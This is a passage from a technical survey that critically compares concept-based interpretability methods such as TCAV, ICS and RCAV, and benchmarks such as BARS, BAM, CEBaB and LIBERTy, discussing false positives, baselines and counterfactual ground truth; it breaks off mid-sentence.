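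Goyal and colleagues suggest a null test for such estimators. They attached a dummy concept at random to half of a set of coloured digits and estimated its effect at 0.003. They stress that passing this test doesn't prove an estimate right, though failing it suggests the estimate is badly wrong.

### Colour without a correlation

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a network to name the orientation of BARS images in which colour was independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly.

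They then checked that the model ignored colour. For each test image, they took the largest absolute change in the output between differently coloured versions of the bar, and averaged these changes over the test set. The average was 0.0011. Because the changes are absolute, a rise for some images can't cancel a fall for others, as it could in a causal concept effect, so this result is about the strongest evidence of non-use in these experiments.

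The network still encoded colour. Linear classifiers trained on its activations separated red from green perfectly on new images, at all three layers.

TCAV nevertheless rated colour as significant at two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, and they were positive at the first two layers but negative at the third. An analyst could therefore have concluded that redness counts as evidence for or against vertical bars, depending on the layer.

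Schrouff and colleagues also trained a network to name the colour. In that network, the linear classifiers could hardly detect orientation, scoring 59, 54 and 51, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. An analyst who checked the classifiers first would have dropped orientation and avoided a false positive. The same check would not have ruled out colour in the orientation network, because the classifiers there detected colour perfectly.

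This study uses a different significance test from the original. Kim and colleagues' paper describes comparing the TCAV scores with 0.5, but Schrouff and colleagues found that the published code compares them with the scores of CAVs trained on random images, and confirmed with Kim and colleagues that the code is the version to follow. Schrouff and colleagues' own test keeps the concept and comparison images but shuffles the labels that mark which is which. A CAV trained on these permuted concept labels uses the same images as the real one but can't represent the concept, except by chance.

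The test used 100 resamples of the images, with ten permuted CAVs trained for each. If the real linear classifier separates new images better than nearly all the permuted ones, the layer encodes the concept. If the real CAVs also give different sensitivities from the permuted ones, the concept counts as important. Colour met both criteria at two layers of the orientation network, so a better null did not by itself prevent the false positive.

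### From 0 to 1 and back

Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts were close to 0 or 1, and rarely near the correct value of 0.5. Training the CAV on a different resample of the same images flipped the scores from one extreme to the other.

A perfectly good CAV can give zero sensitivity when a network encodes a concept but doesn't use it. Suppose the last layer has two activations, the first for orientation and the second for colour, and the network computes its "vertical" score with the weights (1, 0). It multiplies the colour activation by zero, so it doesn't use colour. The ideal colour vector is (0, 1), and the score's sensitivity along it is zero.

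An analyst working from a limited number of images won't get exactly (0, 1). Say the first run gives (0.05, 0.999) and the next gives (−0.05, 0.999). These vectors are less than six degrees apart, and both are excellent estimates. The sensitivities are

$$1 \times 0.05 + 0 \times 0.999 = 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times (-0.05) + 0 \times 0.999 = -0.05$$

The score is linear, so every image has the same gradient, (1, 0), and the same sensitivity. In the first run all the sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 1. In the next run they are all negative, so the TCAV score is 0. The orientation vector (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 1, which is twenty times as large, but its TCAV score is also 1.

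Kim and colleagues' advice to average over many runs helps if the errors fall evenly on both sides, because the average score is then 0.5, but not if the estimates lean slightly to one side. Suppose the first number in the colour vector varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02. About 93 per cent of the runs then give a score of 1. The average score is 0.93, and a t-test over several hundred runs will easily distinguish it from 0.5. The lean is real, but the analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the network relies on colour. Schrouff and colleagues didn't test this explanation for their own network, but a lean of this size would be enough to produce what they saw.

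More images don't necessarily help either, because the signs of the sensitivities can flip just as before even if the errors shrink from 0.05 to 0.005. Wenkmann and Garreau show that TCAV scores can stay unstable even as the CAVs stabilise. Schnoor and colleagues therefore replace each vote of 0 or 1 with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote switches from 0 to 1.

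The votes depend heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the two runs in the example give 0.52 and 0.48, as one would want, but with $\alpha = 100$ they again give practically 1 and 0. One of the settings that Schnoor and colleagues derive makes the vote equal to the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive. This vote accurately reflects uncertainty about the sign, but a tiny positive sensitivity would still get a vote near 1 once there was enough data to be sure it was positive.

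### Measuring the size of the change

Two repairs from 2021 take the size of the change into account. Schrouff and colleagues propose integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which applies the idea of integrated gradients to a CAV. It compares the image's activations $a$ with baseline activations $a'$, for instance those of a black image, and follows the straight line between them:

$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v_C\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \; dt$$

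Here $h_k$ is the probability of class $k$ as a function of the activations. The first factor is how far the image differs from the baseline in the direction of the CAV. The integral is the average sensitivity to this direction between the baseline and the image. ICS is therefore small if either the image hardly differs from the baseline in this direction or the output hardly responds to it. Schrouff and colleagues average ICS over images, instead of counting signs, to get a value for a whole class.

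For the last layer of a two-class network, they derive a short formula. It assumes a baseline at the nearest point where the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5:

$$\text{ICS} = \left(\frac{v_C \cdot w}{\|w\|}\right)^2 \big(p - 0.5\big)$$

where $w$ holds the layer's weights and $p$ is the predicted probability for the image. In the colour example, the bracket is 0.05 in one run and −0.05 in the next. Squaring makes it 0.0025 in both, so the flip disappears. For an image with $p = 0.9$, the ICS of colour is 0.001 and that of orientation is 0.4.

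The square has two side effects. First, reversing the CAV doesn't change ICS, so the sign of ICS at this layer indicates only which class the network predicted, not whether more of the concept would raise the score. Second, errors in the CAV can greatly reduce ICS. If the network relies completely on a concept but the estimated vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with the right direction, ICS falls to a hundredth of its proper value. Schrouff and colleagues warn about this.

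The other repair is the finite step of Pfau and colleagues, who call their method RCAV, short for robust concept activation vectors. For a step of length $\lambda$, the score of an image is the change in the class probability:

$$s(x) = h_k(a + \lambda v_C) - h_k(a)$$

ICS is nearly the same as RCAV when it uses the baseline that Schrouff and colleagues call concept-forgetting, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$. ICS then becomes $h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v_C)$. Both methods measure the effect of a finite step, but RCAV adds some of the concept and this version of ICS removes some.

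They differ in how they summarise a class. ICS averages the changes. RCAV goes back to counting signs:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of images with } s(x) \geq 0}{\text{number of all images in the class}} - 0.5$$

RCAV's dataset score therefore keeps the weakness of the TCAV score. In the colour example, it would be 0.5 in one run and −0.5 in the next. A network that didn't respond to the direction at all would get 0.5, the highest possible value, because RCAV counts a change of exactly zero as positive. Pfau and colleagues rely on a significance test to filter out such cases. Like Schrouff and colleagues, they permute the concept labels, and their p-value is the share of permuted CAVs whose $|S|$ is at least as large as that of the real CAV.

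This test does filter out unused concepts, but sometimes for the wrong reason. If the layers above the CAV are linear and there are two classes, a step in a given direction shifts the prediction towards the same class for every image, so $|S|$ is 0.5 for any vector. All the permuted CAVs then match the real one, and the p-value is 1. The test would reject colour, but it would also reject orientation, which the network does use. Pfau and colleagues observe that $|S|$ rises towards 0.5 closer to the output, but they don't conclude that their test loses power as it does.

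### One benchmark, two verdicts

ICS was correct on BARS. For individual images, its score was close to 0 for colour, about 0.5 for orientation when the bar was vertical, and about −0.5 when the bar was horizontal.

Schrouff and colleagues then computed model contrast scores between the orientation network and the colour network. With ICS and a black image as the baseline, the median contrasts for the two concepts at the three layers were between 0.33 and 0.56. With TCAV scores, the medians were 0, 0 and 1 for orientation and 0.93, 0 and 1 for colour, and in five of the six cases the 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 1.

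They repeated this on BAM, the benchmark with objects pasted into scenes, where the 2019 results had favoured TCAV. The table gives the median contrasts for one object and one scene in a ResNet50, from an earlier to a later layer, with the concept-forgetting baseline for ICS.

| Layer | Dog, TCAV score | Dog, ICS | Bedroom, TCAV score | Bedroom, ICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
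| conv4 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| conv5 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| last | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The ideal contrast for the dog is 0.5, because a count of signs should give it a score of 1 in the object classifier, where it matters, and 0.5 in the scene classifier, where it doesn't. The contrast of 1.00 means that the dog scored 0 in the scene classifier, as if it were strong evidence against the scenes. Yang and Kim would have read this as a perfect result, since in 2019 they ranked methods by the rule that a higher contrast is better. That rule is wrong for a count of signs, because this error raises a method's rank, while the opposite error, in which an irrelevant concept scores 1 and the contrast is 0, lowers it.

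The 2019 result also depended on the choice of layers and concepts. Yang and Kim averaged the TCAV scores over the layers that passed a t-test, while Schrouff and colleagues reported each layer separately. Averaging hides the flips between layers, because scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0 at four layers average to a plausible 0.5. Yang and Kim also tested only the dog, which happens to do well by their rule. At the last layer, the backpack, the bedroom and the bamboo forest each had a median contrast of 0.

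Scores that flip between networks may also explain why random vectors gave TCAV an unexpected contrast of −0.3 in the 2019 results. If a random vector scores near 0 or near 1 in each network, the difference between a few such scores can easily be that far from zero.

Schrouff and colleagues made the test somewhat harder. They calculate the contrast by subtracting the concept's highest score for any class in the second model from its score in the first. With ten classes, an irrelevant concept has ten chances to score 1 by accident, which would push the contrast towards 0. This could explain the results for the scenes but not those for the dog. A contrast of 1.00 for the dog requires a score of 0 for all ten scene classes, so the scores evidently don't flip independently for each class.

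The two studies therefore disagree more about what counts as a good number than about the numbers themselves. I think the 2021 reading is right, and the width of the intervals also supports it. At the last layer, the interval for the dog ran from 0 to 1 with TCAV scores and from 0.70 to 0.79 with ICS, so an analyst could learn very little from a single TCAV run.

ICS values depend heavily on the baseline. The contrast of 0.75 for the dog at the last layer falls to 0.17 with a baseline of zeros, and to 0.05 with a baseline chosen to make the network's output maximally uncertain. Supposedly neutral baselines are also not always neutral. For example, the BARS orientation network classified a plain white image as a vertical bar with full confidence. The user must also choose the step length $\lambda$. Schrouff and colleagues note that a very short step makes every concept look irrelevant and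 a very long one makes every direction look relevant, and they leave its tuning to future work.

ICS also gave low values for relevant concepts at the earlier layers of BAM networks. Schrouff and colleagues attribute this to the large number of activations in those layers, which makes the CAV hard to estimate. They tested this explanation on BARS by reducing the number of training examples per activation from 30 to 0.1, and the contrast fell from about 0.45 to 0.15. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the training images improved the results in most layers. At layers where ICS is low for all concepts, its low values for irrelevant concepts are not evidence that it distinguishes them from relevant ones.

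It is also not entirely clear what removing a concept from the activations means. Schrouff and colleagues found images that looked identical to the originals but had activations on the opposite side of the concept boundary, and the network's prediction didn't change. A step along the CAV therefore need not correspond to any visible change in the concept, and they say it is no substitute for a causal effect.

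### Aprons and sharks

Pfau and colleagues tried to measure false positives in GoogLeNet, a network trained on ordinary photographs and one of those used in the original TCAV paper. They chose negative controls, which are pairs of a concept and a class that should be unrelated. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for the class "great white shark", and counted every significant result as a false positive.

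After correction for multiple tests, TCAV with its usual t-test had a false positive rate of 100 per cent on both controls, while RCAV with its permutation test had a rate of 0 per cent. Without the correction, RCAV's rates were 5 per cent for colours and 13 per cent for textures.

The two methods differ in both score and test, so Pfau and colleagues tried every combination on the shark control, without the correction.

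| Significance test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted concept labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The choice of test affects the rate more than the choice of score. Replacing only TCAV's score lowers the rate from 100 to 93 per cent, replacing only the t-test lowers it to 60, and replacing both lowers it to 13. Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of permuted CAVs don't follow a normal distribution, so a t-test underestimates how much they vary. Scores that cluster at the extremes, as in the BARS results, would have this effect.

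The paper doesn't explain why permuted labels make a stricter null than random directions. A likely reason is that the permuted CAVs still come from real activations, so they tend to point in directions along which real images differ, and the network's output responds to many of those directions. Most random directions correspond to no difference between images, so a real CAV can easily score higher than they do without representing anything the network uses.

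These percentages seem to rest on very few cases. Pfau and colleagues tested five layers, and they name three textures (stripes, dots and zigzags) and four colours. Three textures at five layers make 15 cases, and all six rates in the table are fifteenths, rounded to whole percentages. RCAV's 13 per cent would then be 2 cases out of 15, and its 5 per cent for colours would be 1 out of 20. Even if the 15 cases were independent, a result of 0 per cent would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Neighbouring layers of one network are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap between 2 and 15 cases is still too large to dismiss as noise.

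The more basic problem is that nobody established that these concepts were irrelevant. Pfau and colleagues admit that they had no ground truth for aprons or sharks, and picked the pairs that seemed least likely to interact. I think they may interact anyway. Both methods count negative influence as well as positive, and stripes are plausibly evidence against a shark, since they suggest a zebra or a tiger. If GoogLeNet lowers its shark score when it detects stripes, a significant result is correct and RCAV missed a real effect. BARS doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters changed the colour and saw that the output stayed the same.

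Pfau and colleagues also repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments, in which the concepts were supposed to matter, to check that their stricter test, RCAV, didn't reject too many concepts. RCAV found some concepts significant only at some layers, while TCAV found every concept significant at every layer. But these experiments have no ground truth either, and Pfau and colleagues leave open whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

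They mention that applying the method to an untrained network would make the right answer certain, since no concept has any learned importance there. They decided against this test because CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low false positive rate there might not carry over to trained ones.

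## Inputs edited so that only the concept changes

In the shark test, Pfau and colleagues had to guess that GoogLeNet ignores stripes. In two other experiments from the same paper, they could test a concept's effect directly by changing it in a picture and seeing what happened to the prediction.

The true effect on one prediction is the model's output for the edited picture minus its output for the original. Pfau and colleagues kept these differences separate instead of averaging them into a causal concept effect. This makes the test harder, because a method has to be right about each picture, not only about the class as a whole.

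### Clothes and lymph nodes

The first experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Pfau and colleagues replaced the surface of each garment with a texture from a Google image search. In the training pictures, all T-shirts had spirals, all other shirts had zigzags, and the remaining garments had dots or stripes. They made counterfactual pairs by blending textures, for example by moving a T-shirt's spiral texture 10 per cent of the way towards zigzags. They wanted more realistic pictures than BAM's, where a backpack may float in front of a bamboo forest.

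The second experiment used CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides. Hospitals use different equipment, and a network can learn to recognise the equipment instead of the disease. To imitate this, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of only the cancerous tissue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent, which people can hardly see, and recorded the change in the prediction.

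They compared these true effects with each image's RCAV score, which is the change in probability after a finite step along the CAV, and with its conceptual sensitivity from TCAV.

Their main measure was ordering accuracy, the share of image pairs that a method ranks correctly by the size of the edit's effect. If the edit changes the prediction by 0.02 for one image and 0.05 for another, the method should give the second image the higher score. Guessing gets half the pairs right. They also tested how well each score picked out the quarter of images with the largest effects, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing) and the area under the precision-recall curve (about 0.25 for guessing).

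| | Clothes, RCAV | Clothes, TCAV | Slides, RCAV | Slides, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 64% | 53% | 92% | 45% |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

For the slides, they also report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV, and they conclude that TCAV's explanations of single images are no better than random.

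That conclusion holds for only one of the four layers they tested on the slides. The table below adds the other three and shows how consistently each layer encodes the concept.

| Layer, early to late | Slides, RCAV order | Slides, TCAV order | Slides, rank-one figure | Clothes, rank-one figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% | 50% | 24% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% | 37% | 40% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% | 80% | 40% |
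| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% | 84% | 44% |

The headline comparison uses the layer where RCAV did best and TCAV did worst. At the other three layers, TCAV ordered about 70 per cent of the pairs correctly, which is well above chance but clearly worse than RCAV.

TCAV's inventors also never claimed that it could rank single images, and the TCAV score uses only the signs of the sensitivities. If an edit raises the class probability for every image, a method that gets every sign right will produce a perfect TCAV score even if it orders the images at random. The experiment is therefore no evidence against TCAV scores for whole classes, but it is a good reason not to explain individual predictions with the sensitivities, even though TCAV already computes one for every image.

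### Why TCAV ordered the slides badly

A test by Pfau and colleagues casts doubt on their own explanation for TCAV's errors, which is that the derivative fails to predict the effect of even a 3 per cent change. At the layer where TCAV ordered 45 per cent of the pairs correctly, RCAV still ordered 81 per cent correctly when they shortened its step from 10 to 0.1. The average RCAV score also grew in proportion to the step, from 0.00002 at 0.1 to 0.0002 at 1 and 0.002 at 10. Over such short steps the network's response is close to a straight line on average, so RCAV is itself almost a derivative.

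A more likely cause is the difference in units. RCAV's score and the true effect are both changes in probability. TCAV's sensitivity is normally the slope of the logit, and in one of their comparisons Pfau and colleagues describe their version as a cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradient. This difference can greatly change the order of the images. With two classes, raising the logit by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Two images with equal sensitivities can therefore have true effects that differ by a factor of about 25. Using the derivative of the probability would have made the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't report it.

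The same arithmetic casts some doubt on RCAV's 92 per cent. A step in almost any direction changes the probability most for images near the decision boundary, and so does a change in contrast. RCAV might therefore order many pairs correctly just by detecting which images are near that boundary. Pfau and colleagues found its correlation significant in a permutation test, but they don't report how many pairs a CAV trained on permuted labels would order correctly.

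### When no single vector fits

RCAV did much worse on the clothes than on the slides. It worked best at layers 6a and 6b of the network and gave null results at the others. Pfau and colleagues attribute this to an assumption behind every CAV that adding a concept shifts the activations in roughly the same direction for every image. If zigzags shift one shirt's activations by (1, 0) and another's by (0, 1), no single vector can represent zigzags for both shirts.

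With counterfactual pairs they could measure the shifts. They put the shift of each image in one row of a matrix $D$ and computed its best rank-one approximation $D_1$, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single vector. They then defined

$$r = \frac{\|D - D_1\|}{\|D\|}$$

where $\|D\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If all images shift by the same vector, $D_1$ equals $D$ and $r$ is 0. For the two shirts, the best approximation captures one shift and misses the other, so $r$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

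By this formula, $r$ is the part the single vector fails to capture, so a low value is good. But the paper labels its reported values as accuracies and treats high ones as good. It concludes that the network encodes contrast more consistently than texture, because most of the values are higher for the slides. If the values followed the printed formula, they would support the opposite conclusion. Most likely they are something like $1 - r$, and the printed formula is an error.

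Even if the figures are accuracies, they explain little about RCAV's results. At Mixed 5c they are 37 per cent for the slides and 40 per cent for the clothes, yet RCAV ordered 89 per cent of the slide pairs correctly at that layer and found nothing in the clothes. Among the four layers for the slides, Mixed 6d has the second-highest accuracy but the worst ordering. Pfau and colleagues state that a single vector fits the clothes best at layers 6a and 6b, but their table omits both.

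The figure is also not quite an upper limit on how well RCAV can do, though they treat it as one. Shifts of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a perfect rank-one approximation because both are multiples of one vector, but a step along that vector would move half the images in the wrong direction. Conversely, if a network responds to only a small part of each shift, a CAV that captures that part can work well even if it misses the rest. The underlying problem is still real, and it affects TCAV as much as RCAV because it comes from the vector, not the score.

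### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

A sentence can't be turned into a complaint in small, measured steps, so *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used counterfactual versions written by paid workers. Starting with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, workers rewrote each review to change what it said about the food, service, ambience or noise, and left everything else as it was. If a review praised the lobster, for example, one worker might call it terrible and another might not mention it. Five other workers then judged whether each text was positive, negative or silent on each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts.

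The models under study predict the star rating. Abraham and colleagues trained them on only one version of each review, so that they couldn't learn the effects of the edits directly. An explanation method then had to predict how the model's output would change for each pair. For a pair $(x, x')$, the output $f$ is a list of five probabilities, so the true effect $f(x') - f(x)$ is a vector with five entries. If $E(x)$ is the vector that the method predicts and $N$ is the number of pairs, the error is

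$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x, x')} \text{Dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; E(x)\big)$$

ICaCE stands for individual causal concept effect. Abraham and colleagues used three distances. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two vectors, the norm difference compares only their lengths, and the L2 distance compares both. The table gives the errors for BERT, a 2018 language model. Lower numbers are better.

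| Method | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Plain difference of averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

The "similar review" baseline finds another real review with the aspects that the edited text should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. S-Learner fits a regression that predicts the model's output from the four aspects, much like the regression that beat TCAV on the melanoma classifiers. INLP removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect the aspect, and CausaLM retrains a copy of the language model to stop encoding the aspect. ConceptSHAP divides the credit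 for a prediction among the concepts by averaging what each one adds to every combination of the others.

On every measure, one of the two simple methods was best or close to best, even though neither uses the model's internals. They have an advantage because they use the direction of the edit and estimates of each text's aspects, which TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't receive.

This matters most for TCAV, whose cosine error stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models and all three versions of the rating task. Abraham and colleagues leave the reason open, but their set-up probably explains it. They trained the CAV for food to separate reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't. Praise and complaints were on the same side, so the vector can't tell good food from bad. TCAV also predicts roughly the same effect $t$ whether the edit turns a complaint into praise or praise into a complaint,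 although the true effects, $e$ and $-e$, are opposite. The two cosine distances are then

$$1 - \cos(t, e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \cos(t, -e) = 1 + \cos(t, e)$$

and their average is exactly 1, no matter how good the vector is.

Mentioning a concept doesn't have a consistent effect on the rating either. Removing a complaint about the food raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.00 star on average, and removing praise lowered it by 0.82. A fairer test would have used a CAV trained to separate praise from complaints, with its sign matched to the direction of the edit. ConceptSHAP used similar vectors, so its result has the same weakness.

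TCAV looks better when the model only classifies reviews as good or bad. Its L2 error for BERT is 0.31, as good as S-Learner's, compared with 0.60 for random predictions. But its norm difference is almost the same as its L2 error, at 0.30. A method that always predicted no effect would have identical errors on both measures, because each would equal the length of the true effect. TCAV probably scored well by predicting hardly any change, in a task where many edits don't change the model's prediction much.

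Later researchers used the benchmark to develop new explanation methods. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a copy of the model under study to explain the original. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) has a large language model rewrite the text at explanation time, then runs the studied model on both versions. This method did very well. The same paper develops a more efficient alternative, matching, which looks for an existing text that resembles the desired counterfactual.

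### Counterfactuals from a known process

That ranking reversed on a newer benchmark. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) objected that a language model may do well on CEBaB because it edits text the way people do. They therefore specified the whole process that produces their texts, in which concepts are drawn from a set of equations and GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses them. In the three datasets, models predict violence against nurses from interviews, diseases from patients' descriptions, and the quality of job applicants from personal statements. The texts average more than 300 words.

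In the nurse dataset, gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race has a code from 0 to 3. The department follows from

$$\text{department} = \text{round}(0.5 \times \text{gender} + 0.4 \times \text{race} + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the result is limited to the range from 0 to 3. For a male nurse with race code 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the sum is 1.9, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. To make the counterfactual version, Toker and colleagues set gender to 0 and keep the noise. The sum becomes 1.4, which rounds to 1, intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the interview again with the new values, the same outline and the same background details about the nurse.

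They measure order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. Guessing gives about 0.5. For whole datasets, they rank the concepts by the size of each concept's average effect. They ran ConceptSHAP, with TCAV's vectors as its concepts, on only three of their five models, so the averages in this table cover those three.

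| Method | Violence | Disease | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Model-written edits | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

ConceptSHAP's nine rankings are about what random ordering would produce. This is a bad result for TCAV's vectors, but it doesn't test TCAV directly, because Toker and colleagues didn't compute TCAV scores. They also say ConceptSHAP measures a concept's contribution to predictive performance, whereas the ground truth is how much the output changes. A concept can change the output a lot but add little accuracy if other concepts carry the same information.

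TCAV scores might be impossible to rank because most concepts would be tied. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, 95.8 per cent of the scores from the TCAV tool in Captum, a software library, were exactly 0 or 1. The scores also agreed only moderately with those from the study's own implementation of TCAV (mean correlation 0.41).

Matching has an advantage on this benchmark because its candidate texts come from the same process as the test texts, so they have the right relationship between gender and department. The best version also uses a fine-tuned DeBERTa to compare texts, and DeBERTa is one of the models under study. For single predictions, this version's order-faithfulness was 0.88 on DeBERTa but 0.70 on GPT-4o, where matching on predicted concepts reached 0.68.

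Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for the model-written edits on the applicant data and used the one they describe as the best. By their own figures, another prompt did slightly better, with an order-faithfulness of 0.58 for single predictions, compared with 0.54 for the one they used. That prompt would still have scored far below matching, so using it would not have changed the reversal.

The difference between a model's outputs for two texts is the real effect of swapping one text for the other, whoever wrote them. Toker and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that human-written pairs measure how well a method imitates human editing, not causal effects. The two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB measures the effect of the reviewer mentioning worse food while nothing else changes, and LIBERTy measures how the output would differ if the nurse had been a woman, with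 all the consequences for her career.

CEBaB's question is better for deciding whether a model uses a concept. Suppose a model uses only the department and not gender. In the example above, changing the nurse's gender also moves her to intensive care, so the model's prediction may change and LIBERTy would record an effect of gender. A method that correctly gave gender no importance would then get a lower score. This problem doesn't arise for concepts that influence no other concept, such as the department itself.

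### Edits that change more than the concept

CEBaB also contains unintended changes. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of pairs, including one whose texts should differ only in that the first is negative about the ambience and the second doesn't mention it. But the first says that the guests hated their afternoon at the restaurant, and the second says that they loved it. The ratings are one star and five stars. Under the benchmark, the whole difference would count as the effect of removing one complaint about the ambience. In another pair, the worker who edited the text to describe the restaurant as loud also removed a remark that it is a hotel restaurant.

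The workers' labels offer little protection against other, unintended changes. For 99 per cent of the edits, a majority of workers agreed that the target aspect had the intended value. But the labels cover only four aspects, so a change in the general tone or a missing remark about prices can go unnoticed.

Abraham and colleagues estimated the noise from 176 cases in which two people had edited the same review with the same goal. They found that the two versions' ratings mostly differed by no more than one star, and concluded that the noise has no major impact. But one star is a lot here, because making a review silent about an aspect changed its rating by only 0.47 to 1.37 stars on average, depending on the aspect and the direction. With this noise, even a perfect explanation would have an error above zero, and small gaps between methods don't mean much.

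When a language model rewrites a whole text, the wording can change anywhere. Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o to choose the most likely word every time, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't confine the changes to the concept. Thirteen people checked samples of the texts for them and found the intended values 94 per cent of the time on average, but only 85 per cent in the applicant data. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both texts.

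One of their results suggests that rewording alone can look like an effect. When Llama 3.1, which they had not trained on the task, predicted violence against nurses, its average response was between 0.208 and 0.227 for each of the seven concepts. Race, age, department and length of service seem unlikely to matter equally. A simpler explanation is that any rewritten interview changes Llama's output by about 0.2. The true order of the concepts would then be mostly noise, which is consistent with five of the six methods tested on this model scoring between 0.48 and 0.57. Adding a dummy concept that should have no effect, as Goyal and colleagues did with their coloured digits, would show how much rewording alone changes the output.

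Edited photographs allow a more direct check, because one can see where the pixels changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses image generators such as FLUX.2 to edit concepts in photographs, for example by replacing seagulls with pigeons. A detector and a second model then outline the region where the change should appear. The method accepts an edit only if the pixels changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it. This rejects edits that also repaint the sky, but not edits that also give the birds a different pose. The method doesn't suit concepts such as contrast, which affect the whole picture.

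*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses pairs of original and edited questions to test a new kind of explanation, the reasons that a language model gives in words. It changes one concept at a time in a question, measures the effect on the answer, and compares that effect with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The explanations count as faithful if the effects and these frequencies agree across concepts.

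Edited images can give the wrong answer, so a method that contradicts them may still be correct. The melanoma study's main audit used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to edit concepts in pictures of skin. One positive control was a classifier built to depend on a whitish veil over the lesion. The audit failed to confirm that dependence, but the study's own version of TCAV confirmed it. If the diffusion edits had been the only ground truth, TCAV's correct result would have counted as a false positive.

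## Watermarks and whether the vector points at them

Counterfactual pairs can test the vector as well as the score. Experimenters can add a watermark to a picture, run the network on both versions, and compare the change in activations at any layer with the vector a method proposes. They can also suppress the vector inside the network and check whether it stops depending on the mark.

### A watermark on chess pieces

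In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) trained a small network to tell bishops, knights and rooks apart. They wrote the word "rook" in the top left corner of half the rook pictures in the training set. The network classified 93 per cent of clean test pictures correctly. When they added the word to every test picture, the network called all of them rooks, so its accuracy fell to 34 per cent, roughly the share of rooks. This is unusually clear ground truth, because the word determined the network's answer whenever it was added.

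Their method looks for concepts without labelled examples. It sorts the activations at each position in a layer into clusters and learns a linear detector for each cluster. They used six clusters, looked at which parts of the pictures each detector responded to, and found one that picked out the watermark. The overlap between the region it picked out and the true region (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together) was 0.85. The layer has only four positions per picture, so this mostly shows that the detector responds in the right quarter of the right pictures. Someone who didn't know about the watermark would also have had no reason to prefer six clusters.

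They then measured the mark's influence with RCAV, the finite-step method, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The score was 1 for rooks and −1 for bishops and knights, so the step shifted the model's output towards "rook". The extreme size of the scores means little by itself, since RCAV gives such values for almost any vector when the layers above are linear, as they are here.

### Detecting a mark and carrying its effect

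The method learns two vectors for each concept, because the best vector for detecting a mark is often not the one along which the mark changes the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations. The watermark raises the first by 1, and the brightness of the picture raises both by the same amount $\beta$, which varies from picture to picture. A picture's activations are then

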